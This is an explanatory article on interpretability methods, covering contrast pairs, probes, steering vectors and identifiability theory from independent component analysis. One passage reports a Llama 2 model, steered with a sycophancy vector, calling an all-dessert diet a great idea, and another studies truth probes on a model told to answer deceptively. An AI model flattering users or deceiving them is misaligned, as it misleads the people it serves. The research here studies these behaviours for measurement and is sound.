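# What contrastive data can and cannot identify about a model's internal representations

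## What are contrast pairs, and what does it mean to identify a representation?

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks compute internally. In one widely used type of interpretability method, a researcher runs a language model on two inputs chosen to differ in one respect, such as an instruction to answer honestly and an instruction to lie. The researcher records the numbers the network computes for each input and treats the difference as the model's representation of honesty. The method requires few resources, and researchers use it both to monitor models and to change their behaviour. But the two inputs may also differ in ways other than honesty. Whether the data can distinguish honesty from these other differences is a question of identifiability, a concept from statistics.

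### Activations and probes

A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, often thirty or more, each of which updates the vector at every position. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. An activation, written *h*, is the vector at a given layer and token position for a given input. It is a point in a space with many dimensions, and changing the input can move it in different directions.

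A concept is a property of the input or of the model's state, such as truth or politeness, treated as a variable that can take different values. The entries of an activation carry no labels that match them to concepts, so researchers look for concepts with probes. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a concept from activations:

$$P(\text{concept present} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

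Here *w* is a vector of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher fits *w* and *b* on labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), such work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations.

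Ordinary texts are poor material for identifying a representation because they differ in many ways at once. If the true sentences in a dataset are also shorter and more formal than the false ones, a probe can score well by detecting truth, length or formality. Contrast pairs are an attempt to vary one property while holding the rest fixed.

### From two texts to a difference vector

A contrast pair is two inputs built to differ in a chosen concept and otherwise match as closely as possible. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) makes such pairs from yes-no questions and uses them in contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", made by appending each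 answer to the same question.

The model processes the two texts separately. The researcher picks a layer, records the activation at the last token of each text, and subtracts one activation from the other to get the difference vector. In a model that reads strictly from left to right, the texts are identical up to the final word, so their activations differ only there. The choice of layer varies between studies. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default, while Farquhar and colleagues used layer 30 of 80 in the largest model they tested.

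Burns and colleagues point out that the two texts in the pair differ both in their final word, "Yes" or "No", and in whether they are true. Suppose, as an idealisation, that these two differences add up, with a vector *a* for the change from "No" to "Yes" and a vector *b* for the change from false to true. "Yes" minus "No" is then *a* + *b* for the cat question and *a* − *b* for "Is 22+59=237?", where "Yes" is the false answer.

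To remove the effect of the word itself, Burns and colleagues compute the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts and subtract it from each of them, then do the same for the "No" texts. If half of the questions have the answer yes, the two means differ by exactly *a*, and each difference vector becomes *b* or −*b*. But *b* still contains everything that changes together with truth. For the cat question, "Yes" is the true answer, the answer most people would give, and the more likely continuation of the text, and subtracting means cannot separate these.

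*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) builds its pairs from multiple-choice questions in which one option shows a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the other shows its opposite. The two texts in a pair differ only in the final letter, A or B. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps the question and response the same and changes the instruction before them. One prompt calls for a behaviour such as honesty, and a reference prompt does not.

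Using contrast pairs is different from contrastive learning, which is a way to train a network. The review *Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) describes the general aim of contrastive learning as mapping "similar" inputs close together and "dissimilar" ones further apart. For example, *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) randomly crops, recolours and blurs an image to make two versions of it, and trains an encoder, a network that turns inputs into vectors, to give both versions similar vectors. The encoder learns to discard whatever differs between the two versions. With contrast pairs, the language model is already trained and its weights stay fixed, and the researcher is looking for the part that differs.

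### Three ways to turn pairs into a direction

One difference vector is noisy and depends on the particular question, so researchers collect many pairs and compute a single direction from them. Let $h_i^+$ be the activation on the member of pair *i* that has the concept and $h_i^-$ the activation on the other. If the concept is truth, $h_i^+$ comes from the "Yes" text for the cat question and from the "No" text for the false sum.

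The simplest recipe is the mean of the *N* differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

In the idealised example, *v* equals *b* when half of the answers are yes, because the word vector *a* is then added as often as it is subtracted and cancels out. Im and Li (2025) prove in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that adding *v* to all the negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners, in mean squared distance, than adding any other single vector.

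Zou and colleagues mainly use the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which the differences vary most:

$$v = \underset{\|u\|=1}{\arg\max}\ \operatorname{Var}_i\left[u \cdot \left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)\right]$$

Variation among the differences is distinct from their average. Im and Li note that if every difference were the same vector, the mean would recover that vector exactly, but the principal component would be undefined because the differences would not vary. When looking for behaviours such as honesty, Zou and colleagues avoid this problem by reversing the sign of every second difference, so that a constant shift becomes variation between the shift and its opposite. The sign of the resulting component *v* is still arbitrary, since *v* and −*v* describe the same line. The steering toolkit *EasySteer* (2025) chooses the sign afterwards by checking which members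 of the pairs have the larger average projection on *v*.

The third recipe does not use the pairing. It treats the members as separate labelled examples, fits the linear probe given above (a logistic regression), and takes its weight vector *w* as the direction. As *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) explains, this vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. It therefore depends on the activations' spread as well as their averages, and may not point in the direction an activation moves when the concept changes.

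Researchers use the resulting directions to read a concept from a new input by taking the dot product $v \cdot h$ and treating a high value as a sign that the concept is present. They also use them to steer the model, replacing the activations $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ as it runs, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. When Panickssery and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model about eating only dessert for all meals, adding a vector for sycophancy led it to call this a great idea, and subtracting the vector led it to advise against it.

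The recipes can give considerably different results. Im and Li steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model toward seven behaviours on multiple-choice questions. For corrigibility, which is acceptance of correction by humans, the steered model chose the intended answer 90% of the time with the mean difference, 82% with the classifier and 68% with the principal component. Vector length may explain part of that gap, since Im and Li scaled the principal component to length one and multiplied it by at most three, while the mean difference kept its own length. But the directions differ too. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) compared mean-difference vectors with the first principal component of the activations themselves, for five traits in two models. The cosine between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, where 1 means that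 the vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

### What a direction can be evidence for

Suppose a researcher finds a direction that classifies new statements as true or false well. The researcher could then make at least three claims, which papers often conflate: that truth can be decoded from the activations, that the direction tracks truth and no other concept, and that the model uses the direction to produce its output.

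Accuracy on fresh examples supports the claim that a concept can be decoded, but a probe can also do well by memorising which words go with which label. To correct for this, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) trains a second probe on the same inputs, with a random label assigned to each word, and counts only how much more accurate the real probe is than the second.

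A probe's accuracy alone does not show that its direction follows only one concept. In the multiple-choice pairs of Panickssery and colleagues, the activations always separate by answer letter, A or B, and from about a third of the way through the layers they also separate by behaviour. If the desired behaviour had always been answer A, a probe could have reached perfect accuracy by following the letter alone. Ruling this out requires examples in which the desired behaviour is sometimes A and sometimes B.

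Showing that a model uses a representation requires an intervention, because use is a causal claim. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with the model instructed to answer deceptively. The study split the model's activations into 16,384 component directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few components at a time. Only 2 of the 16 components most aligned with the probe were also among the 16 to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive. Removing components that ranked high on both measures changed the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only on alignment with the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random sets changed 1%. On statements held out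 from the ranking, the gap between the first two kinds of set narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The components aligned with the probe therefore had some effect on the answers, but alignment was a poor guide to which components changed them.

Activations can also affect a model's output even when probes find little information in them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions with ones from another image flipped predictions, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from the activations at those positions, but replacing them did not change the prediction.

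Researchers often make this slip in their writing. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence, often because of verbs such as "encodes".

### Identifiability

Whether a direction follows one concept and no other is a question of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data and the stated assumptions determine it, apart from a stated, harmless ambiguity. It is not identifiable if several explanations fit all the data equally well but differ in ways that matter. Statisticians call the set of explanations that fit equally well an equivalence class.

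The cat example shows how this differs from sampling error. In a dataset where the right answer to every question is yes, every difference vector is *a* + *b* plus some noise that depends on the question. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the typical error in the estimate of *a* + *b*, and with enough questions the error nearly disappears. But nothing in the data determines how much of the sum belongs to the word "Yes" and how much to truth. More questions of the same kind would not help, but a few whose answer is no would. Joshi and colleagues similarly observe that a guarantee of identifiability depends on whether its assumptions hold, not on the size of the model or the amount of data.

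Some ambiguity nearly always remains, and researchers grade results by how much. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the underlying variables behind the activations, say truth, politeness and topic, and let $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_n$ be the variables that a method recovers. Three grades recur in the literature:

- **Up to any invertible linear map**, $\hat z = Az$. The method might return truth plus politeness as one variable and truth minus politeness as another. No information is lost, and a probe with labels can still find truth by adding the two, but neither variable is truth.
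- **Up to a block of variables**, $\hat z_{B_k} = \Psi_k(z_{B_{\pi(k)}})$, where each $B_k$ is a group of variables, π reorders the groups and each $\Psi_k$ is an invertible map. Truth and politeness may be scrambled with each other, even in a nonlinear way, but topic stays out of the mixture if it forms a group of its own.
- **Up to order and scale**, $\hat z_j = c_j z_{\pi(j)}$, where each $c_j$ is a nonzero number. Each recovered variable is one true variable, in unknown units and possibly with its sign reversed. Which is which still has to come from outside the method.

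Recovery up to order and scale implies both weaker grades. Neither weaker grade implies the other, because a linear map can mix variables across groups and a map within a group can be nonlinear. Definitions vary slightly between papers. For instance, *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) allows any invertible function of each variable, while the stricter definition allows only a change of scale. Exact recovery is typically unattainable, according to *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026).

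How much ambiguity is harmless depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that recovery up to a linear map is enough for a yes-or-no classifier, because two classes that a flat boundary separates remain separable after the mixing. They think that steering may require recovering the right block of variables, and that editing a single piece of a model's knowledge requires recovering the individual variables. The paper proposes these pairings but leaves open which grades of recovery are enough for steering and editing in practice.

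## Why can components not be recovered from unpaired data alone?

Contrast pairs take work to build, and a set of pairs covers only the concept the researcher had in mind. It would be easier to record activations on many ordinary texts and have an algorithm find the underlying variables, without pairs or labels. Whether this can work depends mostly on the mixing function, the unknown map from the underlying variables to the observed data. Recovery is usually possible if the mixing is linear, but if it can be any smooth invertible map, no amount of this data is enough. The researcher then has to add other kinds of observations or more assumptions.

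### Linear mixing

Independent component analysis is the classical theory of recovering variables from unlabelled mixtures. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate it with four recorded signals that look like noise. Each recording is a weighted sum of the same four source signals, and the method recovers the sources from the recordings alone. The model is

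$$x = As$$

where *x* is the vector of observed variables, *s* the vector of sources and *A* an unknown matrix of weights. The sources are statistically independent, which means that knowing one of them gives no information about the others. For a language model, *x* would be an activation, and the sources would be variables such as truth and politeness.

Doubling a source while halving its column of *A* leaves *x* unchanged, so the sources can at best be recovered up to order and scale. Pierre Comon's *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (1994) showed that this recovery is possible if *A* is invertible and at most one source has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

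The exception for Gaussian sources comes from their symmetry. A covariance matrix lists the variance of each variable and how strongly each two vary together, and for Gaussian data with mean zero it fixes the whole distribution. If the sources are independent with variance one, the covariance matrix of *x* is $AA^T$. Two mixing matrices with the same $AA^T$ therefore produce identical data. Take two sources and let *R* be a rotation by 45 degrees:

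$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AR = \begin{pmatrix} 2\sqrt{2} & -\sqrt{2} \\ 2\sqrt{2} & \sqrt{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

A rotation followed by its reverse changes nothing, so $RR^T$ is the identity matrix, and

$$(AR)(AR)^T = A\,RR^T A^T = AA^T = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 6 \\ 6 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sources that correspond to *AR* are $s_1' = (s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $s_2' = (s_2 - s_1)/\sqrt{2}$. They are also independent Gaussians with variance one, and they generate exactly the same *x*. If $s_1$ is truth and $s_2$ is politeness, we cannot use the data to distinguish these two variables from their sum and difference. The same problem arises for rotations by angles other than 45 degrees. Principal component analysis does not help, because it uses only the covariance. In this example it would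 return the sum and the difference, since the columns of *AR* point along the directions in which the data vary most and least.

With other distributions, the rotation can be detected. Suppose that $s_1$ and $s_2$ are uniform between −1 and 1. Their scaled sum $s_1'$ reaches its maximum only when both sources equal 1, and then $s_2'$ must be 0. When $s_1'$ is 0, $s_2'$ can lie anywhere between $-\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{2}$. The rotated variables are uncorrelated but not independent, so an algorithm that tests for independence can reject them.

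Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti give a short proof that covers the general case. Suppose that *y* = *Us* is a second set of independent sources, also with variance one. Then *U* must be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Since the entries of *y* are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of functions of one variable each, so its mixed second derivatives are zero. In terms of *s*, this means that $UDU^T$ is diagonal, where *D* is diagonal with entries $d_i = (\log p_i)''(s_i)$ and $p_i$ is the density of source *i*. If the $d_i$ all differ, *U* can only reorder the sources and flip their signs. For a non-Gaussian source, $d_i$ varies with $s_i$, so there is a point at which all the entries differ. For a Gaussian source with variance one, $d_i$ is −1 everywhere. Two such sources always have equal entries, so any rotation between them keeps $UDU^T$ diagonal.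 The proof still holds with a single Gaussian source because the other entries can take values other than −1.

### Nonlinear mixing

Concepts may affect a language model's activations in a nonlinear way. The natural extension of the model is *x* = *f*(*s*), where *f* is any smooth, invertible function and there are as many sources as observed variables. Independence is then far too weak a requirement. According to Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, Georges Darmois published a construction that shows this in 1952, and Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised it in 1999. For two observed variables it runs as follows:

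1. Replace $x_1$ by its rank in the data, $y_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1)$. This is the share of data points whose first variable is no larger, and it is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Among the data points that have the same $x_1$, rank by the second variable: $y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$.
3. Within each such group, $y_2$ is again uniform between 0 and 1. Its distribution is the same whatever $x_1$ is, so $y_2$ is independent of $y_1$.
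4. One can compute $x_1$ back from $y_1$, and then $x_2$ from $y_2$ and $x_1$. The observed data are thus an invertible function of two independent variables, as the model requires.

But $y_1$ is only $x_1$ on a different scale, and $x_1$ may be a mixture of both sources. For example, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the observed variables be $x_1 = s_1 + s_2$ and $x_2 = s_2$. As long as the total is at most 1, the construction gives

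$$y_1 = \frac{(s_1+s_2)^2}{2}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{s_2}{s_1+s_2}$$

The recovered variables $y_1$ and $y_2$ depend on the total of $s_1$ and $s_2$ and on $s_2$'s share of that total. When $s_1$ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and $s_2$ stays at 0.3, $y_1$ rises from 0.08 to 0.125 and $y_2$ falls from 0.75 to 0.6, so a change in one source changes both recovered variables. The mixing in this example is linear, and an analysis that assumed linearity would recover $s_1$ and $s_2$. The same data are not sufficient if the researcher allows for nonlinear mixing.

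There are infinitely many such solutions. The construction could start from $x_1 + cx_2$, for any number *c*, instead of $x_1$. We could also take the finished $y_1$ and $y_2$, which fill a unit square evenly, and rotate each point of a disc inside the square about the disc's centre, by an angle that depends on the point's distance from the centre. This swirl preserves area, so the points still fill the square evenly and the new coordinates are still independent. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the general family, in which any volume-preserving map of the square (or of the cube, for more variables) turns one solution into another. Non-Gaussian sources no longer help, because stretching each recovered variable separately can give it any distribution, including the exact distribution of a true source.

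Research on disentangled representations, in which a change in one underlying factor changes only one entry, has faced the same obstacle. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that for any two or more independent factors *z* that have a density, there are infinitely many invertible maps *g* such that *g*(*z*) has exactly the same distribution as *z*. Under each of these maps, changing any one factor changes every entry of *g*(*z*) almost everywhere. Any process that generates images from *z* has an equivalent that generates the same images from *g*(*z*). A representation that is disentangled with respect to *z* is therefore entangled with respect to *g*(*z*), and it is impossible to tell from the images alone which is the real set of factors.

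The theorem is about arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) allows that structure in real data may lead some methods to the right factors anyway. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets whose true factors were known. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how disentangled the models were. The method and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Some models did turn out better than others, but finding them took labels, because measures that need no labels, such as how well a model reconstructed the images, did not reliably pick them out. Settings that had scored best on one dataset matched or beat a randomly chosen model on another dataset only 59% of the time.

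### Adding an observed variable

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, restored identifiability by assuming that each observation *x* comes with a second observed quantity *u*. This auxiliary variable could be the time of a recording, the experimental condition or a class label. The sources may depend on *u*, but they must be independent of each other once *u* is known:

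$$\log p(s \mid u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(s_i, u)$$

Here $q_i$ is the log density of source *i* for a given *u*. The mixing function stays the same for all values of *u*.

This helps because a false solution can be ruled out unless its components are independent for every value of *u*. In the example of the total and the share, suppose a second group of data, marked by a different *u*, has $s_1$ uniform between 0 and 0.5 and $s_2$ distributed as before. If the total is 0.4, the share of $s_2$ can still be anything from 0 to 1, but if the total is 1, $s_2$ must be at least 0.5, and so must its share. The total and the share are therefore dependent in this group, which rules them out as sources, while $s_1$ and $s_2$ remain independent in both groups.

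To rule out all false solutions, *u* has to affect the sources in enough different ways. The theorem calls this the assumption of variability. Let $w(s,u)$ be the vector that lists the first and second derivatives of each $q_i$ with respect to $s_i$, which makes 2*n* numbers for *n* sources. At every point *s*, there must be 2*n* + 1 values of *u* for which the 2*n* differences

$$w(s,u_1) - w(s,u_0),\; \dots,\; w(s,u_{2n}) - w(s,u_0)$$

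are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Two sources require five values of *u*, and a hundred sources require 201. A label with only two values, such as honest and dishonest, can never meet the condition. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so this does not prove that two values are too few, but the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

The proof also supplies an algorithm. The researcher makes a second copy of the dataset in which the values of *u* are shuffled, and trains a classifier to tell true pairings (*x*, *u*) from shuffled ones. The classifier's score must have the form

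$$r(x,u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi_i\left(h_i(x), u\right)$$

where the features $h_i$ and the functions $\psi_i$ are neural networks. Each term combines *u* with a single feature. With unlimited data and sufficiently flexible networks, the best score is $\log p(x \mid u) - \log p(x)$, which measures how much more common *x* is under this *u* than overall. The features $h_i(x)$ are then the sources, in some order and each up to an invertible function of its own.

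To see why, write $y = h(x)$ for the learned features and $s = v(y)$ for the unknown map from features to true sources. Setting the learned score equal to the best score gives

$$\sum_i \psi_i(y_i,u) = \sum_i q_i\left(v_i(y),u\right) - \log p\left(v(y)\right)$$

Now differentiate both sides with respect to two different features, $y_j$ and $y_k$. The left side becomes zero because each of its terms contains only one feature. The right side becomes

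$$\sum_i \left[ q_i''\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_k} + q_i'\,\frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial y_j \partial y_k} \right] - c_{jk}(y) = 0$$

where $c_{jk}$ does not depend on *u*. Subtracting the equation for $u_0$ from the equations for the other 2*n* values removes $c_{jk}$. What remains is 2*n* linear equations in 2*n* unknowns, namely the *n* products and the *n* mixed derivatives of *v*. By the assumption of variability, the only solution is that all of them are zero. If the product of two derivatives is always zero, no source can depend on two features at the same point. Since *v* is smooth and invertible, each source depends on one and the same feature throughout.

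If *u* changes only the variance of zero-mean Gaussian sources, the dependence on *u* is too simple to satisfy the assumption of variability. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner show that the method then recovers only an unknown linear mixture of the squared sources, and that even this requires at least *n* + 1 suitable values of *u*. The auxiliary variable must also bring information from outside *x*. For example, if $x_1 = s_1 + s_2$ and $u = x_1$, then $s_1 = u - s_2$, so the sources are no longer independent given *u*. For the same reason, a researcher could not replace missing labels with ones computed from the activations. Gresele and colleagues use a second, noisy view of the same sources in place of *u*, which leads to the theory of paired data.

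### Restricting the mixing instead

Another approach uses the same data but assumes more about *f*. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) assumes that the mixing is sparse, meaning that each observed variable depends on only some of the sources. For every source, there must be a set of observed variables that share only that source. For example, if $x_1$ depends on $s_1$ and $s_2$, $x_2$ on $s_2$ and $s_3$, and $x_3$ on $s_1$ and $s_3$, then $x_1$ and $x_3$ share only $s_1$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ share only $s_2$, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ share only $s_3$.

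The researcher then looks for the sparsest mixing function that fits the data. A linear version of this example has six links between sources and observed variables. Rotating $s_1$ and $s_2$ into each other raises the number to seven or eight, so the researcher can rule out the rotated solution. The only exceptions are rotations that swap the sources or flip their signs. This method works even for Gaussian sources, which Comon's theorem excludes. For nonlinear mixing, Zheng and colleagues prove that the sources can be recovered up to their order and an invertible function of each, under some further technical conditions.

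For activations, the assumption means that for any two concepts, some entry of the activation depends on the first but not the second. It fails if every concept affects every entry. Sparse autoencoders rely on a different kind of sparsity, in which few components are active at once but each may affect every entry.

The theorems also differ in how many sources they allow and in whether the mixing must be invertible:

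| Result | Number of sources | Mixing | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comon | At most the number of observed variables | Linear and one-to-one | Each source, up to order and scale |
| Hyvärinen and Pajunen | Same as observed variables | Smooth and invertible | Infinitely many solutions remain |
| Locatello and colleagues | Any number above one | Any, invertible or not | Infinitely many solutions remain |
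| Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner | Same as observed variables | Smooth and invertible | Each source, up to order and an invertible function |
| Zheng and colleagues, nonlinear | Same as observed variables | Smooth, invertible and sparse | Each source, up to order and an invertible function |
| Zheng and colleagues, linear Gaussian | At most the number of observed variables | Linear and sparse | Each source, up to order and scale |

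If a language model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, it fits these assumptions poorly, because no mixing function from the concepts to the activations could be both smooth and invertible.

### Identifiable but hard to estimate

Even an identifiable model can take an enormous amount of data to estimate in practice. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear case in which ten non-Gaussian sources feed into two observed variables along directions spaced 18 degrees apart. The researcher knows the number of sources, their distribution and the spacing, and has to find only the angle by which the directions are rotated together. The data determine this angle up to multiples of 18 degrees, which just relabel the sources.

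Yet estimating the angle to within 4.5 degrees, with a success rate of at least 75% whatever the true angle, takes at least about 60.3 million observations. Because the sources are evenly spaced, their contributions cancel in all the simpler statistics, and the angle affects only averages of products of twenty or more factors. The data are visibly non-Gaussian, but in a way that is the same for every angle. The required sample grows exponentially with the number of sources. The perfectly even spacing makes this an extreme case, but the researcher also starts with far more knowledge than anyone has about a language model.

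Results for auxiliary variables are more encouraging on paper. The proof by Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner takes derivatives of a score that one knows exactly only with unlimited data. Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, replaced this step with one that works for finite samples, and proved that the sources separate better as the sample grows. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives how large the sample must be:

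$$N \propto \frac{n + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 \Delta}$$

where *n* is the number of sources, ε the permitted error, δ the permitted chance of failure and Δ a measure of how strongly *u* affects the sources. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and an auxiliary variable with half the effect takes twice as much.

In simulations, the required sample grew with the number of sources and with 1/Δ as predicted, but more data barely reduced the error. In theory, a hundred times as much data should cut the error by 90%. In the best of the 15 set-ups that Jiang trained, the measured rate implies a reduction of less than 1%. Jiang attributes the gap to training, which stops after a limited number of steps, before reaching the optimum that the theory assumes.

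## What do the theorems guarantee when data come in pairs?

A second observation can replace the auxiliary variable if it shares some of its underlying variables with the first. A candidate solution must then explain both each observation and what the two have in common, which rules out many false solutions. How much ambiguity remains depends on which variables the pairs share and on what the researcher knows or assumes about them.

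Four theorems from 2019 to 2022 cover different kinds of pairs. All of them assume unlimited data and an invertible mixing function that is the same for both members of a pair. Unlike in probing, the researcher trains a new model on the pairs, usually of images, and each theorem applies to every model that fits them perfectly. The theorems don't establish whether pairs of prompts meet these assumptions.

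### Pairs with a known difference

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, split disentanglement into two properties. Their example is a model that draws objects of varying size, shape and colour. Let the numbers $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ represent the true size, shape and colour in an image, and let $\hat z_1$, $\hat z_2$ and $\hat z_3$ be the learned variables from which the model draws the image. The variable $\hat z_1$ is consistent with size if keeping $\hat z_1$ fixed keeps the size fixed, even when $\hat z_2$ and $\hat z_3$ change. It is restricted to size if changing $\hat z_1$ alone changes only the size.

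The definitions also apply to groups of variables. Let *I* be a group, let −*I* be all the other variables, and let $z(\hat z)$ be the true factors of the image that the model draws from $\hat z$. Consistency *C*(*I*) and restrictiveness *R*(*I*) then mean

$$C(I):\quad \mathbb{E}\left\| z_I(\hat z_I, \hat z_{-I}) - z_I(\hat z_I, \hat z'_{-I}) \right\|^2 = 0$$

$$R(I):\quad \mathbb{E}\left\| z_{-I}(\hat z_I, \hat z_{-I}) - z_{-I}(\hat z'_I, \hat z_{-I}) \right\|^2 = 0$$

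where the prime marks a second random draw of some of the learned variables while the others stay fixed. Shu and colleagues call a group disentangled if it has both properties.

A learned variable can be consistent with a factor without being restricted to it, and vice versa. Suppose a model learns $\hat z_1 = z_1$ and $\hat z_2 = z_1 + z_2$, where $z_1$ is size and $z_2$ is shape. Fixing $\hat z_1$ fixes the size, so $\hat z_1$ is consistent with size. But raising $\hat z_1$ while $\hat z_2$ stays the same also lowers $z_2$, so $\hat z_1$ is not restricted to size. If the model instead learns $\hat z_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $\hat z_2 = z_2$, raising $\hat z_1$ alone changes only the size, so $\hat z_1$ is restricted to size. It is not consistent with size, because the size changes when $\hat z_2$ moves and $\hat z_1$ stays fixed. We need consistency to read the size from $\hat z_1$, and restrictiveness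 to change the size without changing the shape.

Shu and colleagues derive rules for combining the properties. By the complement rule, *C*(*I*) holds exactly when *R*(−*I*) does, since both mean that the factors in *I* do not change when the learned variables outside *I* vary. By the intersection rule, *C*(*I*) and *C*(*J*) together imply *C*(*I* ∩ *J*). For example, if the first two of three learned variables are consistent with size and shape as a group, and the last two with shape and colour, then the second is consistent with shape alone. Restrictiveness also follows the intersection rule, and if either property holds for two groups, it holds for their union.

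The intersection rule for consistency requires data whose factors can vary separately. If every large object is red and every small one is blue, no series of images leads from one kind to the other by changing one factor at a time. A learned variable could then represent different sets of shapes among the red and blue objects while still satisfying the rule's premises.

In a share pair, the two images agree in one factor and may differ in all the others. In a change pair, they differ in one factor and agree in the rest, so an ideal contrast pair is a change pair. The main theorem is that if the images agree in the factors *I*, and the model reproduces the pairs by holding $\hat z_I$ fixed, then *C*(*I*) holds. This follows because the measured difference in the factors *I* is always zero in the real pairs, and the model's pairs have the same distribution. The difference must therefore be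 zero in the model's pairs too, which is what consistency means.

Share pairs for size therefore guarantee that $\hat z_1$ is consistent with size. Change pairs for size agree in shape and colour, so they guarantee consistency for that group and, by the complement rule, that $\hat z_1$ is restricted to size. But they do not guarantee that $\hat z_1$ is consistent with size. Suppose two images both have shape 1, but one has size 2 and the other size 5. In the model with $\hat z_1 = z_1 + z_2$, $\hat z_1$ rises from 3 to 6 while $\hat z_2$ stays at 1. Exactly one learned variable changes, as it should, and the same is true of every other change pair for size. Yet $\hat z_1 = 6$ could mean size 5 and shape 1, or size 2 and shape 4. The learned variables are correlated in this solution even if the true factors are independent, but that does not rule it out, since Shu and colleagues allow correlated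 factors.

Share pairs and labels have the opposite gap, since they don't guarantee that changing one variable changes only the matching factor. Shu and colleagues prove this with an example in which one factor is an angle and two others are the coordinates of a point, spread evenly over a disc. A model could rotate the point by the angle before drawing it. The rotated points still fill the disc evenly, so the model reproduces all pairs that share the angle. The model's first variable equals the angle, but changing that variable also moves the point.

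Change pairs for every factor guarantee that $\hat z_1$ is consistent with size, which pairs for size alone cannot do, however many the researcher collects. The pairs for shape and for colour guarantee that $\hat z_2$ is restricted to shape and $\hat z_3$ to colour. By the union rule, $\hat z_2$ and $\hat z_3$ together are restricted to shape and colour as a group, so by the complement rule $\hat z_1$ is consistent with size.

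Shu and colleagues tested the predictions on Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated images of an object in a room, with six factors such as wall colour, object size and viewing angle. They trained 864 generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They trained each model either on data about one factor (labels, share pairs, change pairs or comparisons of which image ranks higher) or on a mixture of two kinds of pairs. The guaranteed property was generally strongest for the factor the guarantee covered. One of the six mixtures was an exception, which they trace to a training setting that kept the model from fitting the data.

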